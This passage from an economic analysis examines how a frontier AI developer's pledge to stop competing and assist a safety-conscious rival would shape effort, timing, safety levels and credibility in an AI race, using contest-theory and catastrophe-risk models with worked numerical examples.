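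Real research probably speeds up less than proportionally with effort. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, computing power keeps growing while a laboratory works and extra research has diminishing returns, so halving the share of computing power spent on research delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. By the same formula, the 41% increase in effort before the trigger when a = 0 would shorten an 18-month stretch to about 16 months, whereas a proportional rule would shorten it to less than 13. The rush to the trigger is therefore less alarming because it saves less time, although the laboratories still spend the money.

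B would also probably not keep up its pace once alone. With no competitor and no impatience, it has no reason to hurry. In that paper's calibration, the contest accounts for about nine-tenths of a laboratory's unwillingness to accept another month of delay, and discounting and exposure to the shared danger account for the rest. The figure is a residual, since the model assumes a racing speed and attributes to the contest whatever the other two factors don't explain. Still, if it is even roughly right, B would slow down a good deal after A's exit, and the 2.67 years in the example would be an underestimate.

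### Committing effort in advance

In the model so far, A and B choose their first-stage efforts at the same time. In practice, one of them may order its chips or announce its budget first, and the other can respond. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit 1987) shows that when contestants are unequal, a favourite that can commit its effort in advance commits more than it would in a simultaneous contest, while an underdog commits less. A comment with the same title, first published in 1992 (Baik and Shogren 2008), defines the favourite as the player with a better than even chance of winning the simultaneous contest.

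An underdog tends to give up when the favourite tries harder, so a favourite who moves first gains by putting in extra effort. If the underdog tries harder, the favourite fights back, so an underdog who moves first gains by looking harmless. Neither effect operates between equals, and moving first brings no advantage.

A and B begin as equals in the running example, but the pledge makes B the favourite. The order of moves then matters a great deal. These are the figures for a = 20:

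| Who moves first | A's effort before the trigger | B's effort before the trigger | Expected total effort | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.3 | 18.9 | 36.6 | 22.8 | 55.0 |
| B | 0 | 36.25 | 36.25 | 20 | 63.75 |
| A | 3.5 | 14.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 67.3 |

If B moves first, it spends 36.25, equal to A's stake and nearly three times what it would have spent without the promise, and A's best reply is to spend nothing. If A moves first, it visibly commits to a small programme and B reduces its effort. Together they then spend 18.1 before the trigger, less than the 25 they would have spent without the promise.

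Both sides prefer A to move first. This is a general result. According to *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models* (Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi, 2010), Baik and Shogren and, independently, Leininger found that when players can choose when to move, the underdog always goes first and the favourite never does. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994), a comment on Leininger's work, adds that total spending is then lower than when both move at once. A pledger could therefore counter the rush by pairing its promise with an early, public limit on its own effort, although this also gives B an 81% chance of reaching the trigger first.

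If A is the laggard in the second stage and can commit first, its best choice is to cut its effort from 18.75 to 8.3. The leader, B, responds by cutting its own from 18.75 to 13.9. Both gain, with A's expected net gain rising from 6.25 to 8.3 and B's from 56.25 to 69.4. So a purely selfish laggard has a reason to promise to ease off, but Dixit's result gives it no reason to quit altogether, which would bring it nothing unless a is positive. The Charter's pledge goes well beyond what would be optimal under this theory for a contestant that cares only about winning.

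These advantages can disappear when effort is hard to see. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), the second mover can pay a small fee to find out what the first has spent. If A moves second and can predict B's best plan, it gains nothing from paying to look, and B then gains nothing from overspending to influence A. Both therefore choose the same efforts as in the simultaneous contest, however small the fee. The advantage survives a small fee if A can observe B's results rather than its spending. An AI developer's test scores may therefore discourage a rival more than its declared budget does, since the rival can't infer the scores from the developer's incentives.

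The conclusion about who moves first also depends on the prize being fixed. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi show that if effort reduces the value of the prize, the contestants may choose to move at the same time, and if one moves first, it can be the favourite. They also find, in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Contests with Positive Spillovers*, that simultaneous moves are possible when effort has beneficial spillovers. Both conditions are plausible in AI, where haste may reduce the value of the prize and developers learn from each other.

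Laboratory evidence on commitment is mixed. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favourites who moved first overcommitted, and that underdogs often made the best available reply. The players wasted significantly more of the prize than theory predicts for simultaneous moves. *Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2024) ran three-player contests with 333 students for a prize of 240 points. When the players moved one after another, theory predicted that the first would invest about 86 points and the last 40, but on average the first invested 64 and the last 80. Later players responded to earlier investment by investing too instead of backing down, and first movers learned over time to expect this. These players were evenly matched, unlike favourites and underdogs, but the result suggests that A might not stand aside just because B had spent heavily.

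### Rewards along the way

For B, the pledge creates what economists call an intermediate prize, a reward for winning one part of a longer contest. This prize is worth 43.75 on top of the value of the leader's position. It differs from the usual kind because only B can win it and winning it ends the race.

*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) studies a race to win a set number of battles, in which the side that spends more on a battle always wins it. If the only prize is for winning the race, a contestant that is far enough behind gives up and the leader wins the remaining battles without effort. If each battle also carries an ordinary prize of its own, every battle is worth fighting. Suppose the final prize is 100 for both sides and each battle pays 10. Level contestants then spend an average of 110 between them on the next battle. They spend about 5.5 when one side is a single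 step ahead, and 10 when the gap is wider. A contestant one step behind wins the next battle less than 5% of the time, but one that is further behind wins it half the time, because both sides are then fighting only for the 10.

AI developers earn money from the products they release during a race, so both sides of a real race have rewards of this kind. Suppose whichever side reaches the trigger first earns 20 in extra revenue. Without a pledge, each side's stake rises to 70 and each spends 17.5. With a believed pledge and a = 20, B spends 25.2 and A spends 12.5. A still spends less than it would without the pledge, but it no longer nearly drops out of contention, and B has to spend more to beat it. Commercial rewards at the trigger therefore offset much of the reduction in A's effort that the pledge causes.

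In *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, Sela and Tsahi consider how to divide a fixed sum between the final victory and the earlier rounds. The division doesn't affect expected total effort when the players are equal, but when they are unequal, an organiser that wants the most effort should award part of the sum early. An exit pledge also moves B's prize forward, from the finish to the trigger, without making it larger, but it lowers total effort because it also removes an opponent from the last stage.

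Mago and colleagues tested intermediate prizes on 108 students in contests where the first to win two rounds took 100 units. Adding 25 units for each round won raised a player's average spending over the whole contest from 60.8 to 76.3. The predicted rise was from 32 to 50.5. Spending therefore rose by a smaller proportion than predicted, but it was far above the predicted level both with and without the intermediate prizes.

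Their second-round figures matter most for an exit pledge. Without intermediate prizes, the winner and loser of the first round were in the same positions as B and A under a pledge when θ = 1, so they were predicted to spend 14.1 and 4.7, respectively. They actually spent 37.0 and 28.1. The winner did spend more than the loser, as predicted, but the loser hardly eased off. If pledgers behave like these students, the fall in A's effort from 12.5 to 7.3 is the least reliable number in the model. A pledging company's staff might keep competing hard to finish first so that the company never has to carry out its promise.

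### Finishing costs, impatience and more milestones

The two-stage model leaves out several features of real races, and some of its conclusions depend on them more than others.

The cost of finishing matters most. In the basic version, B collects the prize for free after A exits. If B has to spend an amount m to finish alone, its stake falls by m but stays above the original 50 as long as m is less than 43.75. B therefore still has more to gain from arriving first over a wide range of m. The saving in total effort is less secure. With a = 0, it disappears once m reaches about 27.5, because the extra effort before the trigger and B's finishing costs then exceed what the two sides would have spent racing each other. With a = 20, it lasts until m is about 45. The last stretch of AGI development might well be the most expensive, in which case a grudging pledge would save no effort. However, B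 may spend some of the finishing cost on precautions, which few people would count as waste.

Impatience weakens the rush when A's help is of little use. The more that help speeds up the project, the harder an impatient rival will work to get it. Suppose both sides discount the future by 10% a year and otherwise behave as in the timing example, with B spending 18.75 after the trigger in either case. A's exit, which is worth 25 to a leading B without discounting, is then worth about 16 if A merely stops, because B has to wait longer on its own, and about 26 if A's team joins in and speeds up the work.

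A pledge can lower early effort instead of raising it when there are more milestones before the trigger. In a version where reaching the trigger takes two successes out of three rounds instead of one, the two sides spend an average of 32.0 in total before the trigger if there is no pledge. With a pledge and a = 0, they spend 35.0, a much smaller rise than in the one-round version. With a = 20, they spend only 14.9. A nearly concedes in the first round because it needs more successes than B to win the whole prize and would still do well in second place, so B has no reason to spend much either. The rush to the trigger is therefore strongest when a single breakthrough decides who reaches it.

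*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains when this kind of discouragement sets in. In races where early wins count permanently, a lucky start discourages the laggard and lets the leader relax, so total effort stays well below the value of the prize however many battles there are. Total effort can approach the prize's full value only if the leader still has reason to keep trying and is always likely to lose its lead. An example is a contest won by the first player to win many battles in a row, where one defeat erases all of a player's progress. If AI development is that volatile, continuing to race after the trigger would take effort worth nearly as much as the prize. An exit would then save the most effort, and B would have the most to gain by triggering it.

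All these versions also assume that B carries on to the finish once A has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two firms earn profits from the technology they have already built, and pushing it further raises the chance of a disaster that ends profits for both. Either firm can stop advancing and keep earning. If one stops, the other goes on at least as far as a monopolist would, then stops when a further advance no longer justifies the risk.

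The paper also gives an upper limit on how far the technology goes when each firm can immediately see the other stop. The limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to freeze its technology. Such a firm overestimates the profit from pulling ahead, so it pushes further than it otherwise would. An exit pledge gives B better grounds for a similar belief, and it also raises B's effort. But B could also be harmed by the disaster, which limits how far it is willing to go. The prize of 100 in the running example doesn't account for this risk.

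## How the pledge affects care over a shared danger

OpenAI gave safety as the reason for its promise, but the running example has so far included only effort. Suppose that continuing to race after the trigger carries some risk of disaster, that A's exit lowers this risk by 10 percentage points, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 200 for A, twice the value of the prize. Stopping then reduces A's expected loss by 0.10 × 200 = 20, so the assistance value a is 20 even if A gets no share of the profits. Danger that remains whether or not A stops doesn't affect the comparison between stopping and racing on.

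A shared danger makes B hurry more, because B can remove a dangerous competitor only by reaching the trigger first. If B would also lose 200 in the disaster, A's exit saves B a further 20, which raises B's stake in reaching the trigger first from 93.75 to 113.75. Compared with the case where only A fears the disaster, B's spending before the trigger rises from 18.9 to 20.8 and A's falls from 7.3 to 6.6.

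B arrives first 76% of the time, so the pledge lowers the risk after the trigger by about 7.6 points on average. But it also raises combined effort before the trigger from 25 to 27.5. If that extra effort adds more than about 7.6 points of risk, the pledge makes everyone less safe.

A pledger that fears disaster enough may not try to win. If A would lose more than 562.5 in a disaster, a exceeds the 56.25 that A can expect from leading, so A would rather come second.

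The 10 points are an assumption. Whether an exit would reduce the danger at all depends on why racing is dangerous and on what the remaining contestant does.

### How rivalry uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which precautions slow teams down. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

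A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the running example, winning is worth 100, losing safely 0 and a disaster −200. Rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 puts a safe loss at 2/3, so e = 1/3. A team with e = 1 would gain nothing from making its rival safer, so the risk of disaster can give a pledger a reason to help only if e is below 1.

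How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en),

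or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams then take more risk, and the most capable team still wins.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and this is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, so the leader can choose at most

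s = Δ/e

without inviting a challenge. With a gap of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% if e = 1 and 40% if e = 1/3. If the gap is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams when µ = 1. In the last column, one team promises to stop if it is behind and the other team believes it, a case Armstrong and colleagues did not study.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public | Public, with one team's pledge |
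|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 21% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three original cases. If a team doesn't know where it stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, but a team that knows it is almost level can see that the same cut would decide the race. Public information is less dangerous than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

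### What a promised exit changes in this model

If the pledger is behind, it quits, and the other team has nobody left to outrun, so it chooses full safety and the danger disappears. The pledge doesn't reduce the danger when the pledger is ahead, so it halves the average risk if the two teams are equally likely to lead.

However, the teams have to find out who is ahead to apply the pledge. If they would otherwise have known nothing, the pledge and the information together lower the risk from 50% to 33% when e = 1, but raise it from 0% to 21% when e = 1/2. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores for their models, so applying a pledge would give them less new information.

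A pledge may also signal that the pledger has low enmity. If the teams differ in enmity, the leader's safety depends on the trailing team's enmity, because the trailing team decides whether to challenge. When A trails by 0.2, lowering A's enmity from 1 to 1/3 lets B raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6, even if A never quits the race. If A leads and B is hostile, A's low enmity does not increase safety.

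*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by all firms that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. The losers value those donations too, so the clause reduces the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the winner donates half, and every firm considers the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 62.5% of its previous level. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32. An exit pledge doesn't need everyone's signature, but it makes losing less bad only for the pledger. B's stake rises from 50 to 113.75.

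The model leaves out the rush to reach the point that triggers the pledge, because capabilities are fixed and the race happens all at once. In the model, all of the danger also comes from competition. In reality, a lone developer could still cause a disaster through ignorance, so the model's pledge could at most halve the risk, even before counting the rush.

### Whether a bigger disaster restrains anyone

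In the running example, enmity is e = V/(V + D), where D is each side's loss from a disaster, so a larger loss lowers enmity. Raising D from 200 to 900 lowers e from 1/3 to 1/10, and the teams in the precipice model become more careful.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a contestant deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. Let π be the chance that the technology is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and S the follower's share of its value, V. The two sides' payoffs are:

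leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a contestant leads or follows, so it cancels when the two are compared. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and S = 0, leading is better whenever V is above 12.5, however bad the disaster. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 62.5 when D = 200, or above 112.5 when D = 400. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this break-even value the "suicide region", where contestants deploy at an expected loss because they expect the other side to deploy if they don't.

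The models disagree because a team in the precipice model controls its own risk by choosing its safety level s, while in Tan's basic model the risk is the same whoever deploys. AI developers can do a good deal to make their own systems safer, so the cancellation is probably only partial. Tan's model does capture the important point that waiting offers no protection if the other side will go ahead anyway.

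Tan does not model an exit pledge, but if B believed such a pledge from A, it would no longer face this comparison. B could instead compare deploying now with deploying later, and would have no reason to accept an expected loss. Tan proposes making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize with the follower. With the numbers above and D = 200, sharing would eliminate the suicide region only if the follower received at least 44% of the value. The winner gives up less under an exit pledge, but the pledge protects only against a competitor that has made it.

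### More time for the leader

B will be safer after A exits only if B slows down or stops earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either firm can stop advancing and keep earning from the technology it has. The timing of the exit matters because the remaining firm's return from a further advance generally rises with the level its competitor has reached. A strong competitor leaves it more customers to win.

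In one example, each firm's share of the market depends on its technology level, and the danger grows by about half with each unit of progress. With one set of illustrative values, if neither firm A nor firm B quits the race, both stop at a level of about 3.5, and the cumulative chance of disaster is 78%. If A freezes its technology at level 2, B goes on to about 2.8 and the chance is 64%. If A freezes at level 1, B stops at about 2.3 and the chance is 54%. A trigger that takes effect early therefore prevents more danger than a late one.

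Where B stops also depends on whether A only freezes its technology or also withdraws its products. If A stops at level 2 and withdraws its products, B faces only a competitor at the starting level. By the same formula, B would then also stop at level 2, with a 46% chance of disaster. The Charter's promise to "stop competing" could mean either freezing the technology or withdrawing the products as well.

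Fudenberg and Koh also describe how an exit could backfire. In the main model, only the more advanced firm creates danger. If a second firm near the frontier added to the danger, A's exit would make further progress safer for B, and they conjecture that B might then race for longer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the gains from slowing down over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory divides its computing power between research, safety work and customers. Safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so slower progress leaves more time to learn.

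When a racing laboratory adds to the danger, it considers only the part that it bears itself, and arriving early improves its chance at the prize. With only one laboratory, neither distortion exists, and the condition for its best speed is the same as under a rule that binds the whole industry.

| Laboratories | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
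| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| One alone, or several under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, and the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figures were right, the exit of one of two laboratories would be worth far more than 10 percentage points. If the starting risk were 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a smaller but still large reduction. The calculation also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, and it leaves out income from customers, which might tempt even a lone laboratory to hurry.

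A shorter delay would still help. In the model, if three laboratories act together but can delay by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. This benefit comes entirely from what they learn about safety during the delay. Without that learning, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so a leader that spent its extra months waiting would be no safer.

Three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which a racing laboratory crosses in about three months. A pledge triggered two years before success would take effect before the 18-month period began. A pledge that required proof that the rival was close to success might leave only weeks to work without the pressure of a race.

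In this model each laboratory chooses one speed and keeps to it, so none can quit when a trigger is met. The closest case is when one of three laboratories cuts its research almost to nothing. The other two reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. With two laboratories, a small cut by one always makes the other slow down a little. With more than two, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps.

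The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also predicts a cautious response. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the total speed and the chance of disaster if AGI arrives. According to a summary by the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026), competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to greater caution.

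This is consistent with the running example, in which B speeds up on hearing A's promise, because the two commitments work differently. A commitment to caution applies whatever the rival does, so B has less to fear and needs less speed. An exit pledge takes effect only after B reaches the trigger, which gives B a reason to get there sooner.

The leader must also be able to see that the other side has stopped. When Fudenberg and Koh let news of a stop arrive late, both firms may race for ever, even though each would stop if it knew the other had. They then add a possible "crazy" opponent that never stops. In one of their examples, disaster arrives at a rate of one per period while either firm advances. If news takes two periods on average, neither firm ever stops when each thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may both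 stop at once or both race for ever. Above 17%, racing for ever becomes less likely as that chance rises. When each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms race for ever at most 4.4% of the time.

These thresholds are low because the danger in the example is so great that even a small chance that the other firm will also stop justifies the risk of stopping. A public exit pledge would raise B's trust in A, and a visible exit would remove B's uncertainty about whether A had stopped. Neither would help A judge whether B is the kind of firm that would stop.

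### Help that speeds up the work

The promise to assist could use up the time gained by the promise to stop. In the earlier timing example, adding A's team to the project halved B's wait after the trigger.

If a disaster reduces A's payoff by 200, each percentage point of risk avoided is worth 2 to A. If A's help makes B faster and brings back 7 of the 10 points avoided, a falls from 20 to 6, slightly less than the 6.25 that A could expect from racing on. Whether the pledge benefits A can therefore depend on the kind of help A gives.

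*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes charging for this side effect. An intermediary would arrange for laboratories to share computing power and data, and would charge a fee that exactly covers the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress. Without a fee, a pledger could still compare the risk that each form of help removes with the risk it adds. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would probably pass that test more easily than lending a data centre.

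Help that improves only safety also changes how fast its recipient works. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if three racing laboratories kept their pace. But they speed up because further progress is now less dangerous, so the risk falls only to 66%. Laboratories under a common rule also speed up, but they start from such a slow pace that their risk still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%. A lone leader faces the same incentives as laboratories under that rule, so safety help is less likely to encourage recklessness after the pledger quits than while the race continues.

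The effect of general resources is harder to judge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at a critical number of firms. The firms' expected payoff from AGI is positive below that number and negative above it, where they still race because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then use them for safety work as well as speed. By that reasoning, giving chips to a sole remaining leader would be less dangerous than giving them to one of many racers, though it would still bring AGI sooner.

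### Being careful and looking careful

A rival benefits from the pledge only if it is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so the pledge also rewards care. In the example where both sides fear the disaster, B's expected net gain is 71.7 if it qualifies and 18.75 if it doesn't, excluding the danger that remains either way, so B should be willing to give up a great deal of speed to qualify. If taking care halved the effectiveness of B's effort before the trigger, its expected net gain would still be 48.7. B would do better to remain careless only if care reduced that effectiveness by more than about 84%.

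The pledge's effect on care may be its most useful effect on safety, because it begins before anyone comes close to AGI. Care that slows B also offsets some of the rush to the trigger. At half effectiveness, B reaches the trigger first 61% of the time instead of 76%.

But B gains just as much from appearing careful. Suppose B can fake the necessary care without spending anything or slowing down, and the only penalty if A finds out is that B fails to qualify. B then does better by faking than by taking real care at half speed, unless A would catch the fake more than about 37% of the time. A can catch it only by seeing how B works internally. Published policies and safety reports are easy to produce, while the most important choices, such as delaying a system after a worrying test, are often invisible from outside.

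Independent audits could help a pledger learn whether a rival is safety-conscious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to measures including internal safety controls and an outside auditor or evaluator. However, the accord is voluntary and does not require them to publish audit results, so an auditor might know whether a rival was safety-conscious while the pledger did not.

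The pledger may also overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals. Tan notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all justified racing by claiming that they would be safer than their competitors. This belief adds what Tan calls a "saviour premium" to the value of being first. The premium equals D times the difference in the chance of a safe outcome, so with D = 200 and a difference of 20 percentage points, it is 40.

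Believing that B is more dangerous also makes stopping less attractive to A. If A trails at the trigger and races on, it still has a 25% chance of winning. If A believes that B's project is 20 points more dangerous than its own, that chance of replacing B lowers the average risk by 5 points. The benefit of stopping then falls from 10 points to 5, and a falls from 20 to 10. A also relaxes little before the trigger, because the pledge lowers its stake only from 70 to 66.25, compared with a drop from 50 to 36.25 if it thinks B equally careful. And if B expects A to reject every competitor as unsafe, B has no reason to spend anything on qualifying.

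A strict test can also keep the race going when an exit would make it safer. In the example, stopping reduces the danger unless B is more than 40 points more dangerous than A. If A had only a 10% chance of winning, stopping would help even if B were 90 points more dangerous, because A would be so unlikely to beat B. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) makes a related point with a model in which the most reckless player determines how much risk everyone takes. The danger there arises from having at least two competitors, so even a careful one could remove it by leaving.

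The pledger has conflicting reasons when deciding how careful a leader must be to qualify for its help. A demanding standard rewards rivals for taking precautions before the pledge is triggered. But once a moderately careless rival is far ahead, refusing to quit because that rival fails the standard adds haste to a race the pledger will probably lose. The pledger could announce a demanding standard and relax it at the end, but rivals that foresaw this would have little reason to meet it.

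## Whether the pledger would keep the promise

B hurries towards the trigger, or takes extra care, only if it expects A to stop. In the running example so far, B has been certain that A will. But A publishes its promise years before it has to keep it, and once B reaches the trigger, A can reconsider whether stopping is better than racing on.

### When stopping pays

A contestant that has fallen behind expects F from racing on and a from stopping and helping. It stops willingly only if

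a ≥ F = V/(1 + θ)².

A promise that meets this condition is self-enforcing, meaning the promiser wants to keep it when the time comes, even if nobody would punish a breach. Solving the condition for B's lead, θ, gives θ ≥ √(V/a) − 1. With V = 100 and a = 20, the lead must be at least 1.24. When θ = 3, stopping is worth 20 to A and racing on is worth 6.25, so A stops. When θ = 1.1, racing on is worth 22.7, so A breaks its promise. The promise therefore fails in a close race, where an exit would save the most effort.

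If A races on, it wins with probability p = 1/(1 + θ), so F = Vp². A therefore stops only if p is at most √(a/V), which is about 45% in the running example. A pledger that is behind has less than an even chance of winning, so in this example it would break its promise only if its chance were between 45% and 50%.

A bigger prize widens the band. If V is 1,000 and a is still 20, θ must exceed about 6.1 for A to stop willingly, so A breaks its promise whenever its chance of winning is above 14%. This matters because OpenAI's promise dates from 2018, a year before it had a commercial subsidiary. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed the company's plans to reorganise, puts OpenAI's valuation at $157 billion in October 2024. A year later the nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a total of about $500 billion.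 A valuation is not the same as V, but if V grew in the same proportion, from 100 to about 320, the lead at which A would stop willingly would rise from 1.24 to 3.

Whether a grows in proportion to V depends on where it comes from. If A's 20 were a one-fifth share of B's prize, it would grow with the prize and the required lead would stay at 1.24. If it comes from a lower risk of disaster, a richer prize does not raise it. Larger commercial rewards therefore make a pledger less reliable if it cares only about safety, but not if it has a share in the leader's success.

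The condition also assumes that A can still save its effort by stopping. Suppose A has already signed for all 18.75 units of chips and electricity that it would use after the trigger, and can neither cancel nor lend them. Because the cost is the same either way, A compares 20 from stopping with 25 from racing on, the value of a one-in-four chance of winning 100. It races on, and would rather stop only once B's lead reaches 4. Developers that sign long contracts for data centres therefore make themselves less likely to quit, unless they can transfer the capacity to the leader.

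### Informing a rival or binding oneself

If a is at least F, A would stop and help even without a promise, so promising only tells B something it may not have known. Telling B can leave A worse off. Suppose a = 20, but A keeps quiet and B expects it to race on. B then spends 12.5 before the trigger, while A, which would accept second place, spends only 8.8 and has an expected net gain of 26.2. If A announces its intention and B believes it, A's expected net gain is 22.8.

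Expected total effort is almost the same in the two cases, at 36.8 and 36.6, but the announcement makes some of it happen earlier. The two sides put in 26.1 before the trigger if B knows about the promise and 21.3 if it doesn't. The best argument for announcing the promise is that B can't try to qualify for a benefit it doesn't know about. If A would lose 200 in a disaster, extra care by B that lowered the chance of disaster by 1.7 percentage points would make up for what A loses by announcing.

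If a is less than F, A needs an outside incentive to keep the promise. A penalty for breaking it must be at least F − a, which is 5 in a level race with V = 100. With V = 1,000 and θ = 3, F is 62.5 and the penalty must be at least 42.5. Instead of a penalty, B could give A a claim on 4.25% of the prize if A stops. In a level race for a prize of 1,000, A would need 23%. With a reward, nobody has to prove in court that A broke its word. But B has to agree to the reward before the trigger, when it may not want to discuss giving up a fifth of its winnings.

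B may be unsure whether A will keep the promise. The exit probability q is the chance B assigns to A stopping when B reaches the trigger. The table keeps a = 20 and assumes that A is as unsure as B about what A will eventually do.

| Exit probability (q) | A's effort before the trigger | B's effort before the trigger | Expected effort after the trigger | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
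| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 52.7 |
| 100% | 7.3 | 18.9 | 10.5 | 36.6 |

A half-believed promise (q = 50%) produces the whole rush but less than two-fifths of the saving. Combined effort before the trigger is 27.0, slightly more than with complete belief, because B still speeds up but A relaxes less.

A promise that A intends to break is worse still if B believes it. If A gains nothing from helping but B thinks that a = 20, B spends 18.9 before the trigger, A spends 11.9, and both then race to the end. The expected total is 68.2, more than if A had never promised anything. The lie also lowers A's expected gain to 13.7, from 18.75 in a race without a pledge, because it makes B work harder.

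So a contestant that cared only about this race would have no reason to make the promise falsely, which is some evidence that those who make it are sincere. But promises also bring benefits outside the race. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that programmers took significant pay cuts to join OpenAI when Sam Altman, its chief executive, was telling recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit (thezvi quotes their profile at length in *OpenAI #16*). If a reputation for high principles is worth more than about 5 units to A in goodwill and lower wages, A gains by pledging insincerely.

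### Commitment and reputation

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up options, provided others can see that they have done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. Schelling pointed out that a company's liability to be sued, though it sounds like a burden, allows it to borrow money and sign contracts, because a promise is of little use if the person making it can't be held to it.

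A pledger could try to use a contract in this way, but the contract would need a test that a court could apply, and a forecast of a rival's chances over two years is a poor test. Schelling also discussed handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. A pledger could let people who gain nothing from winning decide whether to stop. He also suggested breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side always has something to lose by cheating. A might share safety findings first, then lend researchers, while B opened more of its work to inspection at each step. A could then test whether B deserved its help, and B could see whether A was serious, before either had given up much.

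Reputation can also make a promise believable. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, models a monopolist that faces a series of possible competitors. The monopolist loses more by fighting a newcomer than by giving way, so a calculating monopolist would give way to the last newcomer and, by backward reasoning, to all of them. But if the newcomers think there is a small chance that the monopolist is "tough" and always fights, a calculating monopolist will fight early newcomers to look tough to the rest.

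Suppose a newcomer gains b if the monopolist gives way and loses 1 − b if it fights. With n newcomers left, the next newcomer stays out if it thinks the chance that the monopolist is tough is above bⁿ. If b is one half and ten newcomers are left, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep the next one out. If only one is left, the chance must exceed one half.

A pledger has to act on an exit pledge only once, near the end of the race. Like a monopolist facing its last newcomer, it then has the least reason to protect its reputation by doing what it said it would. It has more reason if it expects to keep dealing with the same staff, customers and regulators afterwards, as a company that had lost the race probably would. A company that expected to overtake the leader and build AGI itself might care much less about what those groups thought.

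Rivals can also look at whether the pledger kept smaller promises that came due earlier. In 2023 OpenAI announced that a new team working on controlling very capable AI would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

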